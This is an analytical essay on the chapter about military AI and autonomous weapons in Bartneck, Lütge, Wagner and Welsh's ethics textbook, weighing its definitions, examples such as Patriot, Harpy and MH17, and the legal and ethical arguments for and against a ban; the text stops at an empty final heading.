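# Military AI and autonomous weapons in Bartneck, Lütge, Wagner and Welsh's "An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI"

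## The chapter, its authors and its definition of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that can select targets, fire on them, or both, without a human operator. Armed forces have had weapons of roughly this sort for decades, many of them for shooting down incoming missiles. Philosophers, roboticists and lawyers have argued since the early 2000s over whether states may use such weapons more widely, and governments have discussed the matter at the United Nations since 2014. Bartneck, Lütge and colleagues (2021) discuss the dispute over seven pages in "Military Uses of AI", the eleventh of twelve chapters in *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI*.

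### The book and the people who wrote it

The book is an open-access textbook of just over a hundred pages. The authors wrote it for university students, policy makers and professionals, and hoped that most adults could follow it. Springer, the publisher, says on its page for the book that readers need no technical, legal or philosophical training.

Bartneck, Lütge, Wagner and Welsh wrote the book's twelve chapters in five days, from 2 to 6 February 2019, at the National University of Singapore. They worked in a "book sprint", in which a group drafts a whole book together under a facilitator. The funding came through EPIC, a European Union project for technology partnerships with Australia, Singapore and New Zealand. Springer published the e-book in August 2020. In chapter 1 they promise "balanced and, at times, conflicting viewpoints" on the benefits and deficits of AI, and in chapter 11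 an objective account of the most common arguments for and against autonomous weapons systems (AWS). The short writing time may explain why some sentences in chapter 11 look hasty.

Christoph Bartneck, of the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, studies how people interact with robots, particularly what happens when they treat robots as human. Christoph Lütge holds a chair of business ethics at the Technical University of Munich and sat on the German government's ethics commission for automated driving. Alan Wagner, an aerospace engineer at Pennsylvania State University, works on trust between people and robots and on robots that can recognise when deception is justified and then deceive. He lists military applications among his interests. In 2012 he and the roboticist Ronald Arkin co-wrote a paper on moral decision-making in autonomous systems. The chapter cites this paper and repeatedly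 cites Arkin in defence of AWS. Sean Welsh was a software engineer for telecommunications firms before taking a doctorate in philosophy at Canterbury. His research monograph, *Ethics and Security Automata*, is about machine ethics, the study of how to build moral rules into machines.

None of the four biographies mentions a legal or military career. The four authors sign the book jointly and do not say who drafted each section. Attributing the chapter to Welsh would be a guess, although he had argued publicly against a ban before the sprint and the chapter's definitions stay close to treaty text he had drafted.

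### The law that the chapter takes for granted

Much of the chapter depends on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, including who and what a force may attack. Three IHL principles come up repeatedly.

Distinction, which the chapter calls "discrimination", is the duty to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality rules out attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. An attack that kills civilians can therefore be lawful. Much depends on how "excessive" is interpreted, and the law has no formula for this. Under command responsibility, commanders can be liable for unlawful acts by the forces under them.

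Lawyers disagree about how the first two apply to a machine. The chapter words them as abilities that an AWS must have, namely to distinguish and to calculate proportionality. *Autonomous weapon systems*, a 2020 guide from the University of Queensland, treats it as more natural to read them as duties of the people who plan and decide on an attack, who must take the weapon's likely behaviour into account when they choose it. On that reading, a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians might still be lawful where there are no civilians.

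These discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons which states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. A group of governmental experts did the detailed work on AWS and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In November, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the parties agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

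### What the chapter covers

Bartneck, Lütge, Wagner and Welsh open the chapter with examples of weapons already in service and then define their terms. They report what proponents and opponents of autonomous weapons say about discrimination, proportionality and responsibility in turn. A short passage on regulation follows.

The authors then give the ethical arguments for and against AWS. The arguments in favor are military necessity, the hope of fewer atrocities and civilian deaths, and the need to defend oneself against an enemy who has such weapons. The arguments against are the fear of an arms race, the worry that war becomes easier to start when fewer people die in it, and the dignity argument that being killed by a machine's decision violates human dignity however accurate the machine is. In the conclusion, they remind the reader that existing law already governs AWS. The last of the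 three discussion questions at the end is whether there should be new law as well.

### Define, select, engage

Bartneck, Lütge, Wagner and Welsh take their general definition of autonomy from the roboticist George Bekey, who defined it in a 2005 textbook as the ability to work without a human operator for a protracted period. Such a robot may decide its immediate moves, but generally not its goals. Duration is an awkward measure for weapons. A gun that shoots down a missile does its work in seconds, while an unarmed survey drone may fly for hours with nobody at the controls, yet people argue about the gun. Bartneck and his co-authors acknowledge that the meaning of "autonomous" is controversial for weapons, and they add a second test based on which tasks a machine does alone, regardless of how long they take.

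The jobs that matter are the critical functions of targeting:

- **Define:** decide which classes of object the weapon may attack, for example air-defence radars.
- **Select:** settle on a particular target, this radar and not the one across the valley.
- **Engage:** use force on it.

A weapon that performs one or more of these without an operator is autonomous in the critical functions of targeting. According to Bartneck et al., no existing AWS can do the first, so people still decide what kinds of things these weapons may attack. They set aside autonomy in take-off, landing and navigation as generally uncontroversial.

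The definition requires only "one or more" autonomous functions, so a missile that steers itself to a target its crew has chosen qualifies by performing the engage function alone. That would include many guided weapons that few people have in mind when they talk about "killer robots", the campaigners' term. It also makes sense of a remark early in the chapter that some people count cruise missiles as AWS, a view the authors neither endorse nor reject.

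The authors name four weapons as lethal autonomous weapons now in use. They classify only Patriot by function, but their test is easy to apply to the other three.

| Weapon | What it is for | Who defines the target class | Who selects the target | Who engages it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Defence from the ground against missiles and aircraft | People | The system | The system, once a person has confirmed the launch; in auto-fire mode, on Welsh's account, without that step |
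| Aegis | Defence of ships | People | The system, in auto-fire mode | The system, in auto-fire mode |
| Phalanx | Last-ditch defence of a ship against incoming missiles | People | The system, once switched on | The system |
| Harpy | Attack on enemy radars | People | The system | The system |

Harpy is the clearest case. According to the University of Queensland guide, a crew launches it from behind the battle zone towards an area they have chosen, where it circles and searches for radar signals. It attacks any source it finds without further human approval. Phalanx is one of the close-in weapons, which detect and fire on incoming threats by themselves once activated.

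The chapter introduces lethal AWS as systems that make life and death decisions about human targets, yet its four examples are weapons against missiles, aircraft and radars. People may well be inside the aircraft or beside the radar, but none of the four weapons seeks out people. The chapter also notes that three of them are generally considered defensive. According to Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition for a ban, would limit the ban to offensive weapons and leave out anti-missile defences that fire automatically. So perhaps only one of the chapter's examples, Harpy, is the kind of weapon that the campaigners want to ban.

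### The trouble with Patriot

The chapter's opening list of lethal AWS includes Patriot. A page later, the authors explain that Patriot can select targets by itself but that "by design" an operator must press a confirm button before it launches a missile. An operator who must approve each attack after the machine has selected the target is a human in the loop, which raises the question of whether Patriot is autonomous.

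A few months before the sprint, Welsh had written in an article of his own, *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), for the online magazine Quillette, that Aegis and Patriot count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition when they run in "auto-fire" mode. The chapter does not mention this mode, and there is no reference to a confirm button in Welsh's article.

Patriot still counts as an autonomous weapon under the chapter's definition, because it selects its targets without a person and autonomy in one critical function is enough, whether or not someone must press a button to fire. The two passages still disagree about how Patriot works. If it has an auto-fire mode, the button is needed in only one way of running the system, and "by design" is misleading, because a student who reads only the chapter will conclude that Patriot cannot launch without a person's consent. The chapter cites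 no source for the button, and Welsh does not explain how auto-fire works. Most likely, each passage describes a different setting of the same system, and the chapter should have mentioned both.

The CCW experts faced a general form of this problem. In September 2026 their chair stated for the record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that the group understood its wording to depend on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. Under the capability test, a Patriot battery with a working auto-fire mode would seem to qualify as an autonomous weapon even while its crew confirms every launch.

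### How other definitions differ

The US Defense Department's definition is the state definition that writers cite most often, according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took it as a starting point. The 2012 definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if a supervisor can override it. The current version, of 25 January 2023, keeps that core. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that it also defines an operator as a person, so software cannot fill the role.

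The Pentagon's definition requires both selection and engagement, while the chapter's requires only one or the other. A cruise missile flying to a target its crew has chosen is autonomous under the chapter's definition but not the Pentagon's. The same is true of Patriot when its confirm button is in use. Welsh's article and the chapter he co-wrote therefore apply different standards, although both call Patriot autonomous.

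Even the narrower test is unclear in places. Roff (2016), in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, asked what exactly "select" and "intervention" mean. Is a radar that scans the sky and ranks what it finds already selecting targets, or does selection begin only when the system commits to one?

Like the chapter, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used the term "critical functions" in its 2016 definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) reproduce in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The ICRC names two such functions, selecting, which includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, and attacking, which includes damaging, destroying and neutralising. An AWS does both without human intervention. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC endorses the CCW experts' wording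 as "workable and principled" and urges states not to narrow it.

The December 2025 draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) defines a lethal AWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target while no human operator intervenes in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a person has set the parameters of the target. This addresses the chapter's first function, defining the target class. Bartneck et al. acknowledge that people do this for every AWS now in service, and the experts decided that it should not exempt a weapon. In September the chair gave an example of when a person has determined the group of targets: the attackers have themselves identified a particular enemy formation. If they specify only a class of targets, and the system works out which objects in that class to attack, the system remains an AWS, as Harpy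 would.

These definitions depend mainly on target selection. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an AWS. The chapter's definition includes this element, but it is unusual in treating engagement alone as sufficient and in listing a function that no existing weapon performs.

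Some governments set a much higher threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard collected twelve official definitions. The British one of 2018 requires a system that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", and the French one of 2016 concerns weapons that the French government said "do not currently exist". China in 2018 listed five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the device once it has started and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. No weapon in the chapter's list comes close to meeting that definition. China has supported a ban on the use of lethal AWS, but under its own definition such a ban would not cover Patriot, Aegis, Phalanx or Harpy. Bartneck and his colleagues tell their students that the word "autonomous" is controversial, but they present none of these definitions.

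## The case for banning autonomous weapons, and the replies

In Bartneck and colleagues' account, proponents of AWS answer the legal objections about distinction, proportionality and responsibility, but say little about the objections concerning an arms race, easier wars and dignity. Welsh's article in Quillette gives a fuller reply.

### Distinction

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and leading campaigner, has asked whether a robot could tell a child holding an ice-cream cone from a young adult holding a gun. In the chapter, proponents of autonomous weapons reply that machine vision and other sensors are "quickly reaching parity with humans" at telling objects apart. Welsh makes the same point with Seeing AI, a phone app Microsoft built for people with poor sight. By 2018 it could recognise people, their age and their clothes, and he thought a military version could pick out tanks and the riflemen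 beside them.

This is a pretty good answer to Sharkey's ice cream example. A cone and a rifle look different, and a well-trained system will usually tell them apart, although smoke, distance and an enemy trying to fool the camera all make it harder. But Sharkey's example is easier than the real problem. Human Rights Watch (2012) gave a better one in *Losing Humanity*, in which a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may understand what is going on, while a machine may detect only one person running towards it and two people with weapons.

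The law often depends on this kind of understanding. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they directly participate in hostilities, and that depends on what they are doing and why. The ICRC's question-and-answer document *Direct participation in hostilities* includes the case of a civilian driving an ammunition truck. If he is delivering to a firing position at the front, he is almost certainly participating directly, and the enemy may target him. If he is driving from a factory to a distant port, he is not, even though he and the truck would look the same on camera. The truck itself remains a lawful target.

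The ICRC guidance behind that summary describes a harder case, in which a woman repeatedly looked into a building where troops were hiding so that she could tell the attackers where they were. The experts who discussed the case treated the importance of her information to the attack as decisive, and better machine vision would not establish that.

"An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI" partly concedes this when it says that machines still have difficulty distinguishing peaceful behaviour from fighting. So the reply works for ships, radars, tanks and perhaps uniformed soldiers in the open, but fails where fighters look like civilians. An attacker could program an AWS to hold fire whenever it is unsure, as the law's presumption of civilian status would suggest, but among civilians it might almost never fire.

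Evidence from the field is mostly about weapons' ability to reach a target. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in a study of Ukraine's AI-enabled weapons for the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate in reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, largely because jamming mattered less. Typically a person picks the target and the software flies the last stretch. Such a drone is autonomous under the chapter's definition, since it engages by itself, but its success rate is little evidence of how often it would choose the right target.

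### Flight MH17

The chapter's main example of machines outdoing people at distinction is the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. A Buk missile hit the airliner over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 and killed all 298 people on board. According to the chapter, people operated the missile system, and it had no identification friend or foe (IFF), a device that sends an aircraft a coded challenge and waits for the correct reply. The chapter also cites some observers' view that a more advanced system would have identified the plane as an airliner. Welsh had earlier made a stronger claim in Quillette, that a state-of-the-art autonomous weapon could have recognised the airliner in 50 milliseconds "via an IFF poll".

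The launcher probably did have IFF. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the judges accepted Dutch evidence that the launcher's radar could positively identify its own side's military aircraft as a "friend" and marked everything else, including airliners, as a "foe". Kazianis (2014), in *The Missile Launcher that Shot Down MH17*, interviewed Doug Richardson, an editor at the defence publisher IHS Jane's, who said the launcher has its own IFF. But an Aviation Week article, *Buk Missile System Lethal, But Undiscriminating* (2014), reported no sign of an IFF interrogator on the vehicle. The court's account seems stronger, although the Dutch evidence wasn't really tested because Russia never contested it.

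Either way, IFF would not have saved the passengers. Richardson compared it to a sentry calling "Who goes there?" If no answer comes, the aircraft could be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder. Welsh's poll would have taken only 50 milliseconds, but it could not have shown that the aircraft was an airliner. Airliners do send out a civil transponder signal, but the air-defence expert Pietrucha, quoted in the Kyiv Post, said that the Buk's targeting system ignores such signals because military aircraft often use the same transponder modes.

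The rest of the Buk battery offers a better argument for the machine. A launcher normally works with a command post and a separate search radar. According to *Buk Missile System Lethal, But Undiscriminating*, techniques of the kind that radar uses can analyse the echoes from an engine's fan blades and "should easily" tell a Boeing 777 from a small attack jet. The observers in the chapter may well be right that a more advanced system would have known the plane was an airliner, but such a system already existed and this launcher was operating without it. Autonomy would not have helped, because an autonomous launcher with the same radar as this one and an instruction to fire at foes would have treated every airliner in range as a target.

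The European Court of Human Rights attributed the fault to the way the launcher was deployed. It held that using the launcher alone, without other means of identifying targets, breached the principle of distinction, and it inferred that Russia had taken no such measures. The Dutch government had suggested several, such as asking air traffic controllers what was overhead. The remark in "An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI" that neutral aircraft will not enter contested airspace is also wrong in this case, because airliners were still crossing it.

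Welsh could have used a better example. CSIS's *The Downing of the Malaysian Airliner* compares the case with the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988. The ship's Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending.

### Proportionality

Human Rights Watch argues in *Losing Humanity* that weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires human judgement, because no programmer can foresee every situation. The proponents in the chapter answer that "excessive" is a relative concept which IHL does not define well. This defence is odd because, while it may show that critics should not hold machines to a precision that human commanders lack, it also leaves programmers without a definite standard to code.

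Welsh's own answer in Quillette is a look-up table that matches each kind of target to a weapon. If the AI identifies a ship, it uses an anti-ship missile. It uses an anti-tank missile for a tank and a bullet for an infantryman. He admits that some problems are more complex, such as a tank next to a kindergarten, but sees "nothing that strikes me as impossible to solve".

The table takes a class of target and returns a weapon, so it assigns the tank near the kindergarten the same missile every time. On a Sunday, when the kindergarten is empty, the missile may hurt only the crew, but on Monday morning there are forty children inside. The tank may be out of fuel, or it may be about to shell a village. Each of these facts can change what the law permits, but none of them changes the table's output. A table that looks only at the class of target can choose a weapon able to destroy it, which is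 the task Welsh describes, but it can't get proportionality right.

He could add columns for the people nearby, the size of the blast and the importance of the tank. Machines may become good at counting the children, but somebody would have to decide how many of their lives the tank is worth and enter that figure, because it can't be measured.

A commander could avoid most of this difficulty by setting a limit in advance, such as a rule that the weapon never fires unless its sensors can rule out civilians within 200 metres. The weapon would pass up many lawful shots, but it would not have to assess proportionality. This is probably the best version of Welsh's reply, although he does not make this argument himself. It also fits the University of Queensland guide's view that proportionality is a duty of the people who plan an attack.

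### Responsibility

Human Rights Watch (2015) argues in *Mind the Gap* that command responsibility does not carry over to autonomous weapons. Commanders are responsible for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. A machine has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime for which a commander could be held responsible, and the programmer may have been unable to foresee what happened. The result is a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be blamed for a wrongful killing.

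In Section 5.2, Bartneck and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented war between a Red and a Blue state. Samantha Jones commands the Red air force, and her identical twin, Jennifer, is a hairdresser. Blue has Samantha's face on file but does not know that Jennifer exists. One morning an autonomous drone detects Jennifer taking her daughter to kindergarten and matches her face to Samantha's. Just after Jennifer drops the child off, the drone fires a missile at her car and kills her.

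The book then retells the story with human pilots, who run several images through the same software, look at their own photographs of the general and reach the same wrong conclusion. In the book's view, a court would probably not convict the pilots of a war crime, because they meant to kill an enemy general, which is lawful. The book calls the two cases "very similar" because the drone fired for the same reason as the pilots, and it attributes the fault to the missing data.

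They are similar largely because the pilots in the example check only the face. Real pilots might also wonder why the head of an air force would drive to a kindergarten every morning during a war, and IHL requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target. The example also assumes that somebody already has a reason to look at this woman. Suppose instead, using invented figures, that a drone compares every face in a city of a million people with the general's and wrongly reports a match for one in 100,000. At that error rate, a crew following one lead would rarely flag an innocent person, but the drone would flag about ten.

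The drone also behaves as expected. It follows its rule correctly on incomplete data, whereas the responsibility gap is most worrying when a system does something nobody foresaw. The book does not discuss whether firing a missile outside a kindergarten would have been proportionate even if the woman had been Samantha.

The book's solution is strict liability, under which a party must pay for harm even if it did nothing wrong. A cat's owner, for example, is liable for damage to a neighbour's property however careful he was, and the state that operates an AWS would be liable in the same way. This would also deal with the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no one person seems to be at fault. However, the book's list of hands for the drone includes pilots who "confirmed the target" and pressed the button, and those pilots belong to the other version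 of the story. Without them, the list no longer includes the people closest to the killing, which is what opponents were worried about.

The European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing of MH17 without deciding who had fired the missile, so a court can hold a state responsible without identifying an individual culprit. (This was not strict liability, since the judges found that Russia had done wrong.) Yet many relatives told the court that they were still struggling with who launched the missile and on whose orders. Strict liability determines who pays, but it does not close the responsibility gap, which is about whom to blame.

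In Quillette, Welsh concedes that punishing a machine that feels nothing is pointless, and assigns responsibility to the person who signs off the weapon's configuration at activation, the unit's commander, or both. He says people who install a learning system they cannot explain would be "reckless and negligent". This works well against careless users and gives armies a reason to test their weapons, but it works less well if the officer tested the weapon properly and it still did something no one expected. The officer must then either take the blame for something that was not his fault, which the opponents in the chapter call possibly unjust, or go unpunished.

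Section 5.2 also misstates the law when it says that it is lawful to kill civilians who work in factories making military equipment. The ICRC guidance records general agreement among its experts that workers in an ammunition factory do not directly participate in hostilities, because they only build up their side's capacity to do harm. They therefore keep their protection from direct attack. An enemy may lawfully bomb the factory, even if workers die in the attack, as long as the expected civilian harm is not excessive. The guidance is not legally binding, and its experts disagreed about some similar cases, such as armed groups making improvised bombs. If an AWS used the claim in Section 5.2 as a targeting rule, it could attack the workers in their homes.

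### Arms races and easier wars

In 2015 a couple of thousand scientists and others, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons". They argued that an arms race would be virtually inevitable once one major power pushed ahead with developing them. Because AWS need no rare materials, the signatories expected them to become cheap, reach terrorists and dictators, and end up as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Two of the AI researchers behind the letter, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, have since stressed that a handful of people could launch a thousand AWS, whereas a thousand rifles need a thousand soldiers.

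*An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* supports the arms-race objection with Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world and with Chinese and American spending on AI, and it reports no reply. Welsh gives two replies in Quillette. He first plays down the size of the race by arguing that defence takes about two percent of the world's GDP, so we should expect about two percent of AI to be for defence. He assumes that armies buy AI in the same proportion as everything else, and he misses the point of the letter. If most of the technology is civilian, as Welsh says, more people can get hold of it and turn it into weapons.

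His other reply is that arms races come from mistrust, grievance and rivalry, which a ban would leave in place. That is true, but a ban on a particular weapon can still help rivals who mistrust each other, as the treaties on chemical and biological weapons have to some extent. Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* reports that Evan Ackerman, an editor at IEEE Spectrum, thinks the people who want to build such weapons would ignore a ban. AWS may well be harder to police than chemical weapons, since a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

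Another argument for a ban is that autonomous weapons would make wars easier. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in his 2013 report that once fewer soldiers died, the public might lose interest and armed conflict might come to seem normal. The chapter's only evidence comes from the political scientist Peter Singer's 2009 book *Wired for War*, which reports that the number of targeting missions in Iraq rose dramatically when the United States moved from piloted aircraft to drones. The chapter sensibly adds that politics and technology may also have played a part. But people flew those drones remotely, so the evidence concerns risk to pilots, not autonomy. The war had also already begun, so at most the evidence shows that drones make strikes more frequent within a war.

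Welsh replies that reckless leaders are an old problem, and points to the Paraguayan war of 1864 to 1870, which by his account killed 70 percent of the country's adult men. But he also gives a reason to think AWS might make the problem worse, since he grants that they could tempt commanders into missions deeper in enemy territory and so shift risk onto civilians. He could have replied that anything that protects soldiers makes war less dangerous for the side that has it, and that few people want to ban body armour for that reason.

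### Dignity

The earlier objections would matter less if the machines were good enough, but the dignity argument would still apply. Heyns wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have power over human life and death. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, quoted in Foreign Policy's *In Defense of Killer Robots* (2015), objects that letting machines make such decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". The fuller argument is that a person's dignity demands that another human being consider the circumstances before deciding to kill him. The chapter's account of this argument follows Welsh's article almost word for word but omits his replies.

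Welsh answers in Quillette that the machine does not really decide. Suppose a programmer enters a rule to shoot anyone who wears an enemy uniform and carries a weapon. When the machine's sensors detect such a person and it fires, it is carrying out the decision the programmer made at installation, much as a video recorder tapes a programme at the time someone set.

That seems right about who decides when somebody wrote the rule, but it is less convincing when the system learned its rule from examples. Welsh says that the people who trained the system are responsible, but people can be responsible for a decision they didn't make. More importantly, the programmer chose a description, and according to the dignity argument, someone should consider the particular person who fits it, who might be trying to surrender.

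The dignity argument also counts against older weapons. A gunner who shells a map reference knows nothing about the individuals there, and neither does a pilot who bombs a barracks at night. Defenders of the argument must either condemn much of ordinary warfare or explain why a sensor makes the difference.

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller also argues that critics compare AWS with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and keeps his temper. Decades of psychology suggest that real people in combat are biased, frightened and tired, and he thinks it is only a matter of time before machines comply with IHL better than they do. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that he puts too much faith in technology. His comparison looks lopsided, since he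 judges soldiers by research on real people but machines largely by what he expects them to become.

Heller's point about soldiers still holds despite that criticism. A frightened soldier who shoots at a shape in the dark has not considered anyone's circumstances. A defender of the dignity argument can correctly reply that the soldier was able to hold his fire, but it is hard to see how that helps the person he kills.

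## The case for allowing autonomous weapons, and Sean Welsh's own position

Bartneck and his co-authors give two main arguments for AWS. Robots might commit fewer atrocities than soldiers do, and commanders have a duty to protect their own troops. Welsh made similar arguments in his own articles. But he also called one kind of AWS "clearly unacceptable", and in January 2019, shortly before the book sprint, he published two drafts of a treaty that would ban it.

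### Robots without anger

Ronald Arkin argues that robots could commit fewer atrocities than soldiers. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear or to avenge dead friends, and robots feel neither fear nor a desire for revenge. Arkin thinks engineers could also build robots that follow the rules of engagement and disobey unlawful orders. The chapter adds that soldiers may behave better when a robot is watching them, and that a robot may be able to use non-lethal force where soldiers would have to kill. If robots did save civilians in these ways, military leaders might be obliged to use them.

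Some of these benefits don't require an autonomous weapon. A robot that watches soldiers needs only a camera. Because a robot has no life to protect, it can hold its fire until someone shoots at it, or even after that. This is a good reason to send robots, but it makes it harder to explain why they need to kill anyone.

The main objection to Arkin is that a robot that feels no anger would feel no mercy either. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that compassion restrains soldiers, and that a dictator could turn robots on his own people without fearing they would refuse. Even Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, said at a debate in Davos in 2016 that autonomous weapons would have "no sense of emotion or mercy", according to The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*.

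Arkin's robots would disobey an order to commit a massacre only if somebody had programmed them to, and a government planning one would leave that out. His argument is strongest for an army that wants to obey the law but whose soldiers sometimes lose control, for example after a roadside bomb kills a member of their patrol. It is much weaker for planned atrocities such as Srebrenica in 1995, where commanders organised the killing and obedient machines would have made it easier.

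### Protecting one's own troops

The other argument is that leaders should not expose their soldiers to needless danger. An analysis in Small Wars Journal traces this to the "principle of unnecessary risk", which the philosopher Bradley Strawser proposed in 2010. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 post on the Blog of the APA, goes further, concluding that states are obligated to deploy AWS because nothing else would spare troops as much "moral, psychological, and lethal risk".

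That conclusion applies only to "technologically sophisticated" weapons, meaning those that follow the laws of war as well as the average remotely piloted drone does. Opponents doubt that such weapons will exist, so the condition assumes much of what they dispute. Remotely piloted drones already keep their pilots out of danger, so autonomy has to offer something more, such as sparing the pilot the experience of killing.

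A more practical reason, according to Bartneck and his co-authors, is that people sent to fight an AWS would probably lose. They cite one study for their claim that research has shown "clear advantages" for autonomous systems in some circumstances, such as aerial combat.

*Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes ALPHA, a program that flies a group of unmanned fighters in a detailed simulation. ALPHA follows if-then rules that use loose categories; for example, it fires when the expected accuracy of a shot is "very high". A genetic algorithm tunes the rules by testing many versions and breeding new ones from the best.

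ALPHA commanded four red fighters against two blue ones, all with the same flying performance. Each blue fighter carried eight missiles, four of them long-range, and had support from a radar plane. Each red fighter carried four medium-range missiles and had no such support, and ALPHA had no advance information about how many enemies it faced. Each side therefore had sixteen missiles, but blue's were better.

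Within months ALPHA consistently beat the program that the US Air Force's research laboratory had used before. The tests against people were preliminary. Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel and one of the paper's six authors, called ALPHA the most "dynamic and credible AI" he had seen. Design Engineering reports that ALPHA shot him down every time in protracted engagements. At that stage ALPHA was mainly meant to give pilots a good opponent to train against. These results make it plausible that software could beat a human pilot, but they are weak evidence for "clear advantages".

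DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US Air Force later put AI into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16, and made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the AI flew dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. DARPA (2023) had reported some differences between the early flights and the simulations, but no major problems.

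DARPA's programme manager would not tell reporters who won. He said the purpose was to show that such AI could be tested safely (Defense One, 2024). So the flights are good evidence that software can handle a fighter at close quarters, but they do not show whether it fights better than a person. Neither the simulation nor the flights tested whether the software could tell an enemy from an airliner.

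### Welsh's articles from 2015 to 2018

Welsh refused to sign the 2015 open letter against offensive autonomous weapons. In *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, Welsh (2015) objected that the letter in effect told researchers to stay away from the subject. The letter warned that weapons could "tarnish" the field, and he replied that AI was "born tarnished", since Alan Turing had worked for signals intelligence during the war. He listed six worries that the letter had left out, including distinction, proportionality and the responsibility gap, and argued that AI researchers were the right people to work on them. He said they should read the Australian military's manual on the law of armed conflict, find out which of a soldier's duties a machine could perform, and run experiments, and that governments could then base policy on "hard data".

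This argument supports doing research but leaves open whether anyone should use the weapons. A researcher could sign the letter and still study moral decisions in combat. Waiting for data is also risky, because by the time it arrives, armies may own the weapons and be unwilling to give them up. Eleven days after Welsh's article, The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (2015) asked critics of a ban to explain what endpoint they wanted instead. Welsh came closest to answering in his treaty drafts.

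Welsh (2017) made his positive case two years later in *Three ways robots can save lives in war*, proposing that robots dispose of bombs, clear buildings room by room and guard safe havens for refugees. He argued that if robots can do a lawful military job more precisely than people and with less risk of error, "it is arguably right to let them do it". He called this condition "a big technical 'if'", because the robots would need some representation of what is legal and moral.

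Welsh himself says that bomb disposal is not really in dispute, and people mostly operate bomb disposal robots remotely. Using robots to guard safe havens is a more serious proposal. Welsh has in mind massacres like those in Srebrenica and Rwanda, where a few robots might have stopped the killers at little risk to peacekeepers. But many of the killers in Rwanda were civilians with machetes, who looked much like the people they were hunting. A robot at the gate would have had to tell them apart, which is the kind of distinction machines are worst at making.

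Welsh also argued that letting a machine decide to kill is nothing new. In 1864 Confederate landmines killed several Union soldiers storming Fort McAllister, yet General Sherman did not treat the Confederate commander as a war criminal and even gave him dinner. The example shows that the practice is old, but it is an awkward precedent for Welsh because most states have since renounced anti-personnel mines, largely on the grounds that they cannot distinguish soldiers from children.

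By 2018 Welsh was putting more weight on speed. In Quillette he objected to a rule that a person must approve every attack, because people need time to understand the screen and press a button, and a fast battle may demand several decisions in the same second. He argued that future war will increasingly be too fast for human brains, so countries that insist on human approval may lose.

He is right about missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds, but the need for autonomy is less obvious in attacks. The fighters in the ALPHA simulation started 54 nautical miles apart. At the closing speed of 1,500 miles per hour that Ernest and Cohen give for modern fighters, they would take about two and a half minutes to meet. A missile would cover the distance faster, but a person would probably still have time to approve the attack, though not every manoeuvre. An attack on a stationary tank leaves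 far more time. Jamming may be a better argument for autonomy than speed, since nobody can approve an attack over a jammed radio link.

The speed argument is also partly self-fulfilling. Wars get faster when each side takes people out of its decisions, and each side does so because it expects the other to. That is a reason to want a treaty, if both sides would keep it.

### What "meaningful human control" means

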